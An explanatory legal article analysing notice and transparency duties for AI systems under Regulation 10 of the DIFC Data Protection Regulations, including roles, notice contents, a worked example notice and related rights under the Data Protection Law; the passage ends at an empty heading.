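# Notice and transparency duties for AI systems under Regulation 10 of the Dubai International Financial Centre

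## What is Regulation 10, and who must give notice to whom?

Regulation 10 of the Data Protection Regulations governs how artificial intelligence (AI) systems process personal data in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial free zone in Dubai with its own civil and commercial law, regulators and courts. It took effect on 1 September 2023. If an application or website processes personal data through a system that works with some degree of autonomy, the businesses behind the system must tell people about it on first use. Regulation 10 also sets design standards for these systems and restricts their use in high-risk processing. The news agency ANI reported in *DFSA Advances Competitiveness with AI and New Regulations* (2026) that 52% of firms in the DIFC use AI, up from 33% in 2024.

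### The DIFC and its data protection rules

The DIFC was established in 2004 and enacted its first data protection law that year. An independent Office of the Commissioner of Data Protection followed in 2007, according to the DIFC's page *Commissioner of Data Protection*. Jacques Visser is the Commissioner. The DIFC's consultation papers also list him as Chief Legal Officer of the DIFC Authority, the body that proposes the centre's legislation.

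The current statute, the Data Protection Law, DIFC Law No. 5 of 2020, took effect on 1 July 2020. Article 5 of the DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (2022), a consolidated version, lists protecting data subjects' rights as one of the law's two purposes, and expressly includes "emerging technologies". A data subject is the living person the personal data is about. Most of the law's duties fall on controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor processes it on the controller's behalf. For example, a bank that keeps client records is a controller, and the hosting company that stores them for the bank is a processor. The Commissioner administers the law and its regulations, which supply procedural detail and add specific obligations.

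The DIFC Authority proposed Regulation 10 in April 2023, in *Consultation Paper No. 2* (2023), and took comments until 17 May. It was concerned that AI systems used far more personal data than any earlier technology and increasingly generated their own content. The Authority called such systems "a vastly unknown quantity". It chose to regulate them through data protection duties that businesses already knew, and not to regulate the content of algorithms. The final text came into force on 1 September. The DIFC announced it on 7 September, according to the law firm Clyde & Co in *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023).

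### Systems, Deployers, Operators and Providers

The official text, the DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023), has guidance footnotes that explain what the DIFC meant by its wording. Readers need both the wording and the footnotes to work out which duties each party has.

A "System" is a machine-based system that operates autonomously or semi-autonomously and can process personal data and generate output from that processing. The purposes of the processing may be defined by people, by the System itself, or by both. The DIFC adapted this definition from OECD guidelines and the draft EU AI Act. It says in a guidance note that it did not intend to include purely automated systems, which have no autonomy and which humans control deterministically, because the Data Protection Law already has provisions on them.

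The definition clearly excludes a program that rejects every loan application below a fixed income, and clearly covers a chatbot built on a large language model. Credit scoring is harder to classify. A scoring model's weights may be learned from thousands of past loans rather than written by hand, yet the model has no latitude once it is running and returns the same score every time for the same applicant. The guidance note contains no test for such a case. Clyde & Co count predictive AI among the systems covered, which would include the scoring model, and a bank would be unwise to assume that it falls outside the definition.

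A "Deployer" is either a person under whose authority, on whose direction or for whose benefit a System runs, or a person who receives the benefit of its operation or output. That person need not host or supervise the System, or set any of its purposes. A "Provider" develops a System, or has one developed, to make it available to others. An "Operator" is a Provider that operates or supervises the System for a Deployer and on the Deployer's direction.

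Regulation 10.3.4 treats a Deployer as a controller and an Operator as a processor under the existing law for everything the System does with personal data. The regulation adds these terms because a controller, by definition, determines the purposes of processing. If a System can generate its own purposes, there may be no human or company that fits that definition, and nobody would have the law's main duties. The DIFC compares the System to an employee. The Deployer is responsible for what the System does, much as an employer is responsible for staff, and must keep it within limits that humans have set.

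For example, a bank in the DIFC might use a credit-scoring System that a software vendor built and runs for it on the vendor's own servers. The bank is the Deployer and counts as a controller, even though it doesn't host the System. The vendor is a Provider because it built the System to sell. It is also an Operator because it runs the System at the bank's direction, so it counts as a processor. The client who applies for a loan is the data subject.

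Small changes to these facts change the roles. If the vendor licenses the software and the bank runs it in-house, the vendor is still a Provider but no longer an Operator, and Regulation 10 does not require a Provider that isn't an Operator to notify anyone. The compliance consultancy Waystone uses the terms more loosely in *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, classing a third-party vendor that supplies an AI system as the operator without considering who runs it. An outsourcing company that runs a System somebody else developed and sold is not a Provider, so it cannot be an Operator either. It would presumably be an ordinary processor under the law, and the bank would remain the Deployer.

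The second part of the Deployer definition is very wide. A client who gets a loan decision in two minutes arguably receives the benefit of the System's output. Individuals are mostly exempt, because Article 6(4) of the law excludes purely personal or household activity. A company that borrows from the bank, on a score built partly from its directors' records, has no such exemption. Taken literally, the definition could make the borrower a second Deployer of the bank's tool. The DIFC's guidance notes are inconsistent. One describes the Deployer as whoever authorises or benefits from the System, and another as a party that both benefits from it and has authority over it. Only the narrower description excludes the borrower. The DIFC probably did not want borrowers to issue notices about their bank's software, but the definition should have ruled this out.

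### What triggers the notice

Regulation 10.2.2 requires a notice when someone uses "an application or website service employing Systems to Process Personal Data". The notice is due when the System is first used or accessed. It must alert users to processing that humans do not initiate, control or direct, and describe the System's purposes, output and design.

The regulations define neither "application" nor "website service". Under Regulation 1.1.3, an expression without capital letters has its natural meaning, and in ordinary usage an application is any program that does a job for the person using it. Both a bank's internal tool and the app on a client's phone would then count. Nothing in the text limits the duty to products for the public, except arguably the pairing with "website service".

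The phrase covers robots and other devices less clearly. In a consultation that closed on 18 July 2026, the DIFC proposed changes to Regulation 10, including new guidance for Systems with a physical form. *AI and Data Privacy*, by the law firm Hadef & Partners, explains that their notice would have to be accessible through a common means of interaction, such as a voice-controlled assistant. The proposal makes sense only if the DIFC thinks that the duty already covers devices, or should.

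The timing of the notice depends on a person's initial use of the System, not of the application around it. Suppose a client has used a bank's app for ten years and the bank adds an AI assistant. The client should get a notice on first opening the assistant. Under Regulation 9, which covers marketing and other digital communications, the controller must instead inform people when it collects their data. Regulation 10 has no transitional rule for people who were already using a System on 1 September 2023.

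Training a System does not trigger the notice. Regulation 10.2.1 covers personal data that goes into a System's learning processes and requires Deployers and Operators to follow the general principles in Article 9 of the law, which include transparency. A person whose records helped to train the scoring model but who never applies for a loan is not entitled to the Regulation 10 notice itself.

### Users who are not data subjects

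The drafting is weakest on who receives the notice. Regulation 10.2.2(a) requires a notice "alerting users". If a branch clerk types an applicant's details into a scoring tool, the clerk is the user, and the applicant, who never sees the screen, is the data subject. Read literally, the provision entitles only the clerk to a notice.

The literal reading has reasonable support. The drafters used the defined term "Data Subject" elsewhere in Regulation 10, and wrote "affected party" when they gave people a right to request certain evidence, so they had the words to cover everyone whose data a System processes if they had wanted to. The timing rule also supports this reading, since a person who never uses or accesses a System has no initial use.

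But the contents of the notice make little sense if the clerk is its only reader. The notice must explain how the System affects the exercise of individual rights under the law, such as erasure, and the clerk has no such rights over the applicant's data. The DIFC also explains in a guidance note to this paragraph that the duty is meant to ensure that "concerned individuals" whose data the AI processes, here the applicant, know about the System and have enough detail to assess the risks and decide whether to object or withdraw the legal basis for the processing.

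The guidance therefore favours the applicant, but it does not settle the matter. It is hard to read "users" as "data subjects" on the strength of a note about purpose, and the DIFC does not say when a person who never touches the System should get the notice. The sensible course for the bank is to give two notices, one to the clerk inside the tool and one to the applicant before the clerk enters any details, perhaps on the application form. An applicant who gets no Regulation 10 notice can still rely on the general information duties in the Data Protection Law.

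The problem is worse with digital likenesses. According to another guidance note, running a System that resembles the appearance or behaviour of an identifiable person counts as processing that person's data, even if the resemblance is accidental. If an avatar happens to sound like a well-known broadcaster, every user gets a notice, but the broadcaster may never open the application and so may never see one.

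### "A Deployer or an Operator"

Regulation 10.2.2 places the duty to give notice on "a Deployer or an Operator" without specifying which. Law firms interpret this differently. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) says both Deployers and Operators must give notice. Baker Botts's *DIFC Addresses Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Data Processing* says most of the obligations fall on Deployers, and lists notice among Deployers' duties.

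Mayer Brown's reading has some support from the preceding paragraph, Regulation 10.2.1, which uses the same phrase, "a Deployer or an Operator". The DIFC explains in its guidance note that both must comply there. However, that paragraph concerns the Article 9 principles, for which the law already makes both controllers and processors responsible. Baker Botts' reading fits the general scheme better, because Regulation 10 treats the Deployer as the controller and the DIFC describes the Deployer as generally accountable for compliance. The guidance note on the notice itself does not mention the point.

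Read literally, "or" means that one notice from either party is enough. The wording leaves open whom the Commissioner should pursue if neither gives notice. The bank has the stronger reason to act, because it is accountable as controller and deals with the client directly. But it will usually need help from the vendor, which knows how the System works and what safeguards it contains. The obvious solution is a contract under which the vendor supplies the information and the bank publishes it. A vendor that relies on such a contract should still check that the notice appears, because the regulation names the vendor too. According to Hadef & Partners, the 2026 proposals would not change how responsibility is divided between Deployers and Operators.

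### Firms inside and outside the DIFC

The Data Protection Regulations apply to any person to whom the Data Protection Law applies, so the scope of the notice duty depends on Article 6(3) of the law. The DIFC amended that article in a 2025 statute that also gave data subjects a direct right to sue. The amendment took effect on 15 July 2025, according to the law firm Kennedys in *The Dubai International Financial Centre amends the Data Protection Law*.

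Article 6(3)(a) covers controllers and processors incorporated in the DIFC, wherever they process personal data. A DIFC bank that scores applicants in Riyadh on servers in Frankfurt owes them the same notice it owes applicants in Dubai. Article 6(3)(b) covers firms incorporated anywhere else, if they process personal data in the DIFC as part of "stable arrangements". It would cover a foreign bank's DIFC branch, which is not separately incorporated. Article 6(3)(b) now names sub-processors, the firms that processors hire, alongside controllers and processors.

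Article 6(3)(b) previously excluded occasional processing, but the DIFC has removed that wording. In *An Analysis of Adopted Amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law*, Hadef & Partners conclude that even a one-time contract may now count as a stable arrangement, because the DIFC's guidance accepts any existing, valid agreement or relationship that is legally binding or recognised.

The DIFC also deleted Article 6(3)(c), under which processing took place "in the DIFC" only if the equipment or staff were physically there. If the vendor in the example has its servers and engineers in Ireland, the old test put its processing outside the DIFC. Law firms differ on whether that has changed. Baker McKenzie consider the position substantively the same, while DLA Piper, in *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025), think it remains to be seen whether the Commissioner will read "in the DIFC" more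 broadly. The DIFC Authority wrote in *Consultation Paper No. 1* (2025) that the law should cover processing that "originates in the DIFC" under stable arrangements. That description fits a client's details being sent from a DIFC branch to a server in Ireland, so the Irish vendor should plan on being covered.

The Authority proposed extending the law to any firm that offers goods or services to people in the DIFC or monitors their behaviour there, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does for people in the EU, but the proposal was not adopted. A foreign investment app therefore owes no Regulation 10 notice merely because some of its customers work in the DIFC. It would owe one if it also processed their data there under a stable arrangement. Hadef & Partners warn that this condition can cover a wide range of outside firms, citing a 2024 decision of the DIFC courts on the ride-hailing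 company Careem, which used pick-up and drop-off points inside the centre.

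## What must the notice say?

Regulation 10.2.2 sets out the contents of the notice in two paragraphs. Under paragraph (a), the notice must alert users to processing that people do not initiate, control or direct, and indicate how the System affects users' rights. Paragraph (b) also requires a "comprehensive, true and plain" description of five things: the purposes that people have set, the limits on any purposes the System can set for itself, its output, its design principles and safeguards, and the codes or certifications on which it is based.

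Firms cannot leave any of this out of the notice as a trade secret, although the DIFC lets a Deployer or Operator protect intellectual property by redacting some of the evidence that people can request later. This should do vendors little harm, because in the notice firms must describe purposes, limits and principles rather than code.

### Processing that people do not direct

The alert covers technology that "may undertake" processing without human direction. A firm must therefore disclose what the System can do, even if the System has never done it.

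The phrase "not human-initiated, controlled or directed" is ambiguous. It could mean processing that no human initiates, controls or directs, or processing that lacks at least one of these kinds of human involvement. The difference matters because a person starts most uses of AI, as when a client types a question into a chatbot. If the chatbot then selects records and generates inferences from them without human direction, the firm must tell the client under the second reading but not under the first.

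Changes made after the 2023 consultation favour the wide reading. The DIFC's April draft limited the alert to "further Processing", so a firm could have argued that the alert covered only what a System did after finishing the client's task. The final text covers "any Processing" and adds an example in brackets.

The example is badly drafted because it is supposed to illustrate processing that people do not direct, but its first case is a System "restricted to only Processing Personal Data for specific human-defined purposes". Mayer Brown treat it as a separate disclosure requirement, so that the notice must explain whether the System is confined to human-defined purposes or can define others. The example also makes sense if setting a purpose is different from directing the work. A firm may tell a System to assess each client's tolerance for risk but let it choose which data to weigh, and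 how. People have then defined the purpose but do not direct the steps. A notice that covers both who sets the purposes and who directs the steps would satisfy either interpretation.

### Does a fully human-directed System need a notice?

A System confined to human-defined purposes still seems to need a notice, so the first case in the brackets is hard to dismiss as a mistake. The definition of a System expressly includes machines that process data only for human-defined purposes, and paragraph (b)(i) requires the notice to describe those purposes.

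Software with no autonomy, such as a spreadsheet that applies a fixed formula, falls outside the definition and needs no notice. Having staff supervise an autonomous tool does not exempt it, because it is still autonomous.

The difficult case is a semi-autonomous tool that an employee starts, watches and can stop. Suppose an adviser asks a System to draft a portfolio, checks the data it used and approves the result. The firm might argue that people initiate, control and direct everything, so there is nothing for the alert to cover. It could add that paragraph (b) only lists what the notice under paragraph (a) must "also" include, so if (a) requires no notice, neither does (b).

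This argument has some textual support but is probably wrong. The duty arises from the use of the application. The statement on rights and the five descriptions in paragraph (b) do not depend on how closely staff supervise the System. The firm should give the notice and explain in it that an adviser starts and supervises the processing.

### Human review of decisions

A credit-scoring System can work entirely within purposes a bank has set and still reject applicants without anyone looking at their files. The notice must show how far people set the purposes and direct the processing, but neither paragraph expressly requires a statement that a human reviews each decision.

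The drafters evidently considered human involvement in decisions but chose not to make it a standard item in the notice. They put the closest equivalents elsewhere in Regulation 10.2.2. Whether a System makes decisions solely by automated means belongs in a register that people can request. Evidence of the algorithms that make a System seek human intervention is also available only on request.

The notice may still have to mention review indirectly. Paragraph (b)(iii) requires a description of how the firm uses the output, and if an adviser checks each suggestion before a trade, that check is part of the use. If the System is built to pause for approval, the pause is also a safeguard under paragraph (b)(iv). Whatever the firm writes about review must be true, so if staff approve hundreds of suggestions a day without opening them, the notice should not claim that advisers review each one.

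### The effect on individual rights

The notice must indicate how using the System affects the rights covered by Article 29(1)(h)(ix) of the Data Protection Law, which concerns processing that will restrict or prevent rectification, erasure or objection. The DIFC's data protection office wrote in its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024) that this article had received little exposure before Regulation 10. The office also expects the Deployer to satisfy itself that people understand the impact.

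A typical problem is that a person's data cannot easily be removed from a model trained on it. "Your rights may be affected" would not be enough in that case, because it does not identify the right or the obstacle. If a System has no effect on these rights, the firm would do well to say so, because clients otherwise cannot tell whether there is no effect or the firm never checked.

### Purposes, and limits on new ones

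The DIFC's guidance note defines human-defined purposes as those that people set in advance and "hard coded" into the System, and that the System cannot change. Self-defined purposes are those the System can generate itself.

This distinction suits conventional software better than chatbots. A firm often sets a large language model's purpose through written instructions, which the model receives with each conversation and can misread or ignore. It is unclear whether such instructions count as hard-coded. The firm should describe the purpose either way, but it should not promise that the System cannot use data for anything else unless a separate control, such as a block on access to other databases, prevents that use.

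If a System can set further purposes, paragraph (b)(ii) requires the notice to describe all the human-defined principles and limits that govern how it does so. This item was not in the April 2023 draft, which required only "the purposes". The guidance calls for an exhaustive set of detailed principles that the System cannot alter. Regulation 10.3.2(a) bans any System that can set purposes outside human-defined limits, so a firm with no such limits to describe would also breach that ban. Mayer Brown also thinks that human-defined purposes must prevail over the System's own. That goes a little beyond the text, which limits self-defined purposes but does not rank them against human-defined ones.

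The notice describes the limits on new purposes, but not the purposes the System later sets within them. Because the notice is due on initial use, a client may never receive a Regulation 10 notice of a purpose the System adopts six months later, which is a serious weakness in a rule designed for machines that change what they do.

Regulation 10.3.2(a) also permits "human-approved" purposes, which the notice paragraphs do not mention. For example, a System may propose a new use of client data that a compliance officer then accepts. The System did not adopt that purpose alone, but it does not fit the guidance note's description of a human-defined purpose because nobody set it in advance. The notice should explain who approves such proposals and on what grounds.

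### Output, design and codes

Paragraph (b)(iii) covers both the System's output and what happens to that output afterwards. If a risk score from an investment tool also goes to the firm's lending department, the notice must disclose this.

Under paragraph (b)(iv), the notice must describe the principles behind the System's design and operation, including any built-in safeguards that ensure compliance. Regulation 10.3.1 requires Systems to be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable, but repeating those words in the notice doesn't describe the System. The firm needs to explain what the designers did, such as preventing a scoring model from using an applicant's nationality. Staff training may be useful, but it is not built into the System. The Deployer will usually depend on the vendor for these details. Regulation 10.3.1(c) also requires that the processing be explainable in non-technical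 terms, so if the vendor cannot supply a plain description, the System's design may also be a problem.

The last item, paragraph (b)(v), concerns the codes, certifications or principles on which the System is designed or developed. The regulation lists possible sources:

- the Dubai Digital Authority;
- the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation;
- UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture;
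- the AI framework of NIST, the US standards agency;
- guidelines on new technology for financial institutions, from the UAE central bank and three financial regulators;
- other codes that the Commissioner may designate.

The notice "may include" these, so a System need not follow any of them. In its 2023 consultation paper, the DIFC Authority said the aim was to encourage the use of codes or standards. In its award application, the DIFC calls the approach "plug and play", meaning developers can work from any template principles or frameworks, within reason, subject to consultation if the Commissioner asks for it.

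The April 2023 draft did not mention NIST, and it asked for codes that the System "complies with". The final wording is easier for firms to meet, because they have to identify the codes the designers worked from but not confirm that the System complies with them. It is also less useful to clients, since a System designed around the OECD's principles may still fall short of them. If the designers used no code, a true and comprehensive notice should disclose that.

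### An invented example

Suppose a wealth manager in the DIFC adds a chatbot to its client app. A software vendor built the chatbot and runs it at the firm's direction. The chatbot profiles clients, suggests portfolios and can set some further purposes for itself. This invented example assumes that the chatbot does not carry out the high-risk processing covered by Regulation 10.3.3, for which a System may not set its own purposes without human approval.

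The firm could draft its notice as follows:

| What the notice must cover | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Processing that people do not direct | "This chatbot uses AI. When you ask a question, it decides for itself which of your answers, holdings and past transactions to look at, and what they suggest about your attitude to risk. Nobody directs these steps." |
| Effect on rights | "You can ask us to correct or delete your chats and risk score, and you can object to profiling. The AI does not learn from your chats, so using it does not limit these rights. If you object, an adviser will assess you instead." |
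| Human-defined purposes | "We use your data to estimate how much investment risk suits you and to suggest a portfolio." |
| Limits on further purposes | "The chatbot can find new uses for your data, but only to warn you about problems with your own account, such as too little cash for a planned payment. It can use only data you gave us or that is already in your account. It cannot use your data for advertising, lending decisions or guesses about your health." |
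| Output and its use | "The chatbot gives you a risk score from 1 to 7 and suggests one of our 12 portfolios. You see the suggestion before anyone checks it. An adviser reviews it before we make a trade. We keep the score and use it in your annual review." |
| Design principles and safeguards | "The vendor designed the chatbot to treat clients with similar finances alike and to give reasons. It does not use your sex or nationality to set your score. It cannot open other clients' records, and it passes you to an adviser if your answers conflict." |
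| Codes and certifications | "The vendor used the AI framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. No outside body has certified the chatbot." |

Many firms would be tempted to write a shorter notice: "Our AI assistant uses advanced technology to personalise your experience and improve our services. Experts supervise it at all times. It is OECD-certified and meets leading ethical standards. See our privacy policy for your rights."

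That version would fail for several reasons. It is not comprehensive, because it omits the profiling, the risk score and the chatbot's ability to set purposes, and "improve our services" could cover almost anything. The claim about experts is untrue, since clients see suggestions before an adviser does. The claim about certification is also untrue, because the OECD publishes principles for AI but does not certify products. Referring to a privacy policy is not enough, because the notice itself must indicate the effect on rights. Under Regulation 6.2.2, the Commissioner may investigate misleading notices, and misleading claims about certifications or codes, as unfair or deceptive practices.

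A notice can also be too technical, for example when a firm copies the vendor's technical documentation. "The model performs retrieval-augmented inference over client records to generate a suitability vector" may be true, but few clients would understand it.

The seven entries in the table are a lot to read before asking a chatbot a question. The regulation does not specify a layout or whether a firm may show a short alert with a link to the rest. A link on the opening screen that leads straight to the full description seems defensible, because the client can read everything on first use. Scattering the same information through a general privacy policy would be risky.

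### The changes proposed in 2026

The DIFC issued Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026 on 18 June, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Update June 2026* (2026), and accepted comments until 18 July. Gulf News' *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* (2026) reports that the DIFC wanted to make the rules clearer and more practical as AI spreads through financial services. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public report that the DIFC had enacted the changes, so firms should keep following the 2023 wording.

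One amendment would broaden "principles" to "policy frameworks" in paragraph (b). Hadef & Partners (2026) explain that firms could then cite a wider range of governance documents when describing how a System was designed. This change would do little harm in the item on codes. Extending it to the limits on self-defined purposes would be a mistake, because the current guidance requires detailed rules there and a "policy framework" could be much looser.

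A new paragraph (b)(vi) would apply where the relevant codes, certifications or frameworks are still in development or do not exist for that type or use of System. The notice would have to set out the measures taken to comply with Article 14(3) of the law, which covers privacy by design and by default. In the example, these might include a default setting that keeps a client's chats out of the risk assessment until the client chooses to include them. The Commissioner could also request an impact assessment or convene a body to review the System.

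This would be more useful to clients than a bare statement that no code exists. The new paragraph's scope is uncertain, though, because the OECD's principles are general enough to cover almost any AI system. A firm could argue that a relevant framework always exists, so the paragraph never applies. The DIFC could avoid this by requiring the privacy measures in every notice. These measures overlap with the safeguards that firms must already describe.

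The proposals would also add "safety", including the assessment of physical harm, to the design concepts in Regulation 10.3.1. The notice must describe safeguards that ensure compliance with Regulation 10, so it would have to cover safety too.

According to Hadef & Partners, the proposal that robots and other devices make their notice accessible, for example by voice, would be guidance to paragraph (a), not a change to it. A spoken notice is arguably possible already, because Regulation 10.2.2 does not require the notice to be in writing. Length is the harder problem, because few visitors to a bank would listen to a robot recite all seven entries in the table. "Accessible" suggests that the robot could give a short alert and supply the rest when asked, but the DIFC should state this in the final guidance.

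## How does the notice extend the transparency rights that already existed?

Before Regulation 10, the 2020 Data Protection Law already required controllers to tell people how they used personal data and how any automated decisions worked. The Regulation 10 notice repeats some of that information and adds facts about the System itself. It also draws on an unusual clause in the Data Protection Law, under which a controller that clearly warns people it cannot correct or erase their data may later be entitled to refuse when they ask.

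The 2025 amendments do not appear to have changed Articles 29 to 38. The DIFC Authority proposed changes to the law's scope, data sharing, advisory committees, court claims and fines, as well as minor edits to the wording. Dubai Media Office's *DIFC announces enactment of amendments to select DIFC legislation* lists changes to scope, data sharing and remedies, and Hadef & Partners' analysis of the material changes mentions none to these articles. A firm relying on their exact wording should check the current version in the DIFC's legal database.

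### What Articles 29 to 31 already required

When a controller collects data about a person from that person, Article 29 of the DIFC's law requires it to explain at that time who it is, what categories of data it processes and why, who will receive the data and whether it intends to send the data abroad. It must also give its lawful basis, the legal ground for the processing, such as consent or a contract. If it relies on its "legitimate interests", it must say what they are.

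The controller must provide further information only "in so far as" it is necessary for fair and transparent processing. This includes how long the controller will keep the data and what rights the person has. If the controller uses automated decision-making, including profiling, the further information also includes "meaningful information about the logic involved", the significance of the processing and its possible outcomes.

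The law does not define "meaningful". A bank that scores loan applicants would probably have to name the main factors and explain how they affect the result, for example that missed payments lower the score and that a low score can lead to refusal. The source code would not help most applicants. Because the information is due before the bank makes any decision, it cannot explain why a particular applicant was refused.

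Article 30 covers data from other sources, such as a credit bureau. It requires a similar list of information, but the controller must also name the source. The controller has up to a month to inform the person, or less if it contacts the person or discloses the data sooner. Disclosure to a processor counts, so a bank that sends bureau records to a vendor's scoring System must inform the applicant by the time the vendor first receives them. The controller is exempt if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

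Article 31 requires the information to be in writing, but a controller may give it orally if the person asks and the controller has verified their identity. The controller may also direct people to a public privacy policy if it is clear and easy to find.

### Automated decisions under Article 38

Article 38 gives people the right to object to a decision based solely on automated processing, and to require a manual review. The right applies only if the decision has legal consequences for the person or otherwise seriously affects them. A refused mortgage would almost certainly qualify, but a chatbot's suggestion that a client read an article about bonds would not.

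There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, another applicable law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. DIFC law that requires monitoring for fraud, money laundering, terrorism or tax evasion falls under the second exception. None of the exceptions applies to minors. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based solely on automated processing of special categories of data, such as health data.

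Even under the contract and consent exceptions, a controller must have safeguards that include, at least, the ability to review the processing manually. A bank might argue that it needs automated scoring to enter into a loan contract, though that is debatable if its loan officers could assess the application themselves. Even if the bank is right, it must still be able to review the scoring manually.

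Neither the older articles nor Regulation 10 expressly requires firms to tell people about the right to a manual review. Article 29 lists the rights that a controller must mention, including access, erasure and objection to processing, but it omits manual review. A client could read every required item without learning that they can ask for a person to review a refusal. The general duty of fair and transparent processing arguably fills the gap, and a firm that makes automated decisions should mention the right anyway.

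### What the Regulation 10 notice adds

The main differences are as follows:

| | Article 29 | Article 30 | Regulation 10 notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Controller | Controller | Deployer or Operator |
| To whom | The person who supplies the data | The person the data is about | "Users", and probably data subjects who never touch the System |
| When | On collection | Within a month, or sooner on first contact or disclosure | On first use of, or access to, the System |
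| What it covers | Purposes, lawful basis, recipients, rights and the logic of automated decisions | Much the same, plus the source of the data | Processing that people do not direct, purposes and their limits, output, design and codes |
| Effect on rectification, erasure and objection | Required if the processing will restrict them | No matching item | Required |
| Exceptions | Information the person already has | The same, plus impossibility, disproportionate effort, legally required disclosure and professional secrecy | None in Regulation 10.2.2 |

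The notice repeats some information that controllers already had to give, such as their purposes. The description of a System's output also overlaps with the existing disclosure of the "possible outcomes" of automated decisions. Regulation 10.2.2 has no exception for information people already have, so a firm must repeat these items even if its privacy policy covers them.

The most important addition concerns purposes that a System sets for itself. Article 9 requires purposes to be specified, explicit and "determined at the time of collection", and Article 29 requires the controller to disclose them at that time. Neither article provides for a System that finds a new use for the data months later. Regulation 10 addresses this by requiring the notice to describe the limits within which the System can choose purposes. But Article 9 still applies, so any later use must also be compatible with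 the original purposes. For example, if a client gave a firm data for investment advice, a System should not start using it to price insurance, however carefully the notice describes the System's limits.

The description of safeguards and codes is also new. It adds to the information about a decision's logic under Article 29, because an applicant who knows only the factors behind a credit score cannot tell whether anyone tried to prevent bias.

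The notice duty also applies to Operators. Articles 29 and 30 bind only controllers, so a vendor that ran a System for a bank could previously leave all the explaining to the bank.

The Regulation 10 notice does not replace the information required by Article 29 or 30. It need not state the lawful basis, the storage period or who else receives the data. People still need the Article 29 or 30 information, because they cannot decide whether to withdraw the legal basis for the processing without knowing what that basis is. A firm would do best to present the two together.

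### The rights-restriction statement

When processing will restrict or prevent rectification, erasure or objection, Article 29(1)(h)(ix) requires the controller to clearly and explicitly explain the expected impact. The controller must also satisfy itself that the person "understands and acknowledges" the extent of the restrictions.

Machine learning is an obvious case. Suppose a wealth manager decides to train its chatbot on clients' conversations, and its engineers cannot remove one client's contribution from the trained model. The firm would need to take these steps:

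1. Before collecting the conversations, it works out which rights the training will restrict, and for which data. It can still delete the stored conversations, so the restriction applies only to whatever remains in the model.
2. It tells clients in writing: "We will use your chats to train our chatbot. After that, we cannot correct or remove what it has learned from them, or stop it using what it has learned if you object. We can still correct or delete our stored copies."
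3. It checks that each client understands this, and records the client's acknowledgement.
4. If a client later asks for erasure, it deletes the stored copies and decides whether the law excuses it from removing the rest.

The third step is unusual for a privacy notice, which normally only has to be available and clear. The law does not specify a method. A tick box records an acknowledgement but is weak evidence of understanding, since people tick boxes without reading. It would be better to ask the client what will happen to the trained model if they request deletion, and to explain again if they answer wrongly. That is practical for an investment app but much harder for a robot greeting visitors in a lobby.

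Regulation 10 requires less than the law does, because the notice need only "indicate" the effect on these rights. A brief indication might satisfy the regulation but fail the law's stricter test. Firms should therefore write notices that meet the stricter test, especially if they want to refuse requests later.

### When the statement excuses a refusal

Two articles let a controller use the statement as a defence. Article 33(4) applies when rectification or erasure is "not feasible for technical reasons". The controller does not breach the law by refusing the request if it collected the data from the person and its statement was "explicit, clear and prominent" about the manner of processing. The statement must also have said expressly that the action requested would not be feasible, so a warning about erasure alone does not excuse a refusal to rectify.

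Article 34(3) is the equivalent for objections. If the controller collected the data from the person and can show that it gave a sufficiently clear statement, it may continue processing "in the same manner".

| What the person asks for | Can the statement excuse a refusal? |
|---|---|
| Correction of inaccurate data | Yes, if correction is technically infeasible |
| Erasure of data that is no longer necessary | Yes, if erasure is technically infeasible |
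| Erasure after an objection, where the firm has no overriding grounds | Yes, if erasure is technically infeasible |
| Erasure after withdrawing consent, where no other lawful basis exists | No |
| Erasure because the processing is unlawful or the law requires deletion | No |
| An end to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task | Yes, if the processing continues in the same manner |
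| Manual review of a solely automated decision | No |

The consent exception gives firms a reason to avoid relying on consent. The law calls the right to withdraw consent "absolute", so a firm that trains a model on that basis must be able to deal with withdrawals, whatever warning it gave. If the firm relies on legitimate interests instead, the warning may protect it. But a person's interests or rights can override the firm's, and the inability to erase data should count against the firm when the two are weighed.

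The phrase "not feasible for technical reasons" will be the hardest to apply to AI. A firm can often remove a client's data from a model by retraining it without that data, but doing so for every request could be ruinously expensive. The firm would argue that this cost makes erasure infeasible, and the Commissioner could reply that the obstacle is financial, not technical. The Commissioner's reading fits the text better, because the drafters could have written "disproportionate effort", as they did in Article 30. Even so, few regulators would want to order a firm to retrain a large model to remove one paragraph of chat.

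Article 34(3) contains no such condition. It requires the firm to state that implementing an objection would not be possible, but does not expressly require this to be true. A false statement could still breach the DIFC's rules on misleading notices, which expressly refer to Article 29(1)(h)(ix).

The words "in the same manner" also limit the defence when a System sets its own purposes. If a firm warned clients that it could not stop using their chats to improve a chatbot, it cannot rely on that warning once the System begins using the chats to predict which clients will leave. It is less clear whether the defence covers direct marketing. Article 34(3) refers to objections generally, but Article 34(2) links that provision only to objections to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests. The safer course is to stop marketing to anyone who objects.

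Articles 33(4) and 34(3) also set a standard for the quality of the information without mentioning whether the person understood or acknowledged it. A firm that gave an excellent statement but did not check for either would breach Article 29, yet it could argue that it still had the defence. The Commissioner should reject that argument, because the same paragraph requires both the statement and the check, and without the check the person may lose a right unknowingly.

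A firm can also lose the defence because of a warning's timing or format. A bank that adds an AI assistant in 2026 may already hold ten years of a client's records. A warning on the assistant's opening screen comes too late to be an Article 29 statement about those records, so it probably does not excuse the bank from erasing them. A spoken warning from a device may not be enough, since Article 31 generally requires writing. Although the article lets firms use a public privacy policy, a warning on page 14 of that policy is unlikely to be "prominent".

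A firm with a valid defence still has duties to the person. If it cannot correct an error that the person did not cause, and the error harms them, it must give all reasonable assistance in limiting the damage. For example, a bank whose model was trained on a false record of default might write to other lenders at the client's request. The firm must also draw people's attention to the right to object, prominently and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. As a result, a firm may tell clients about this right in one message and explain in another that objecting will not work.

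### Data that did not come from the person

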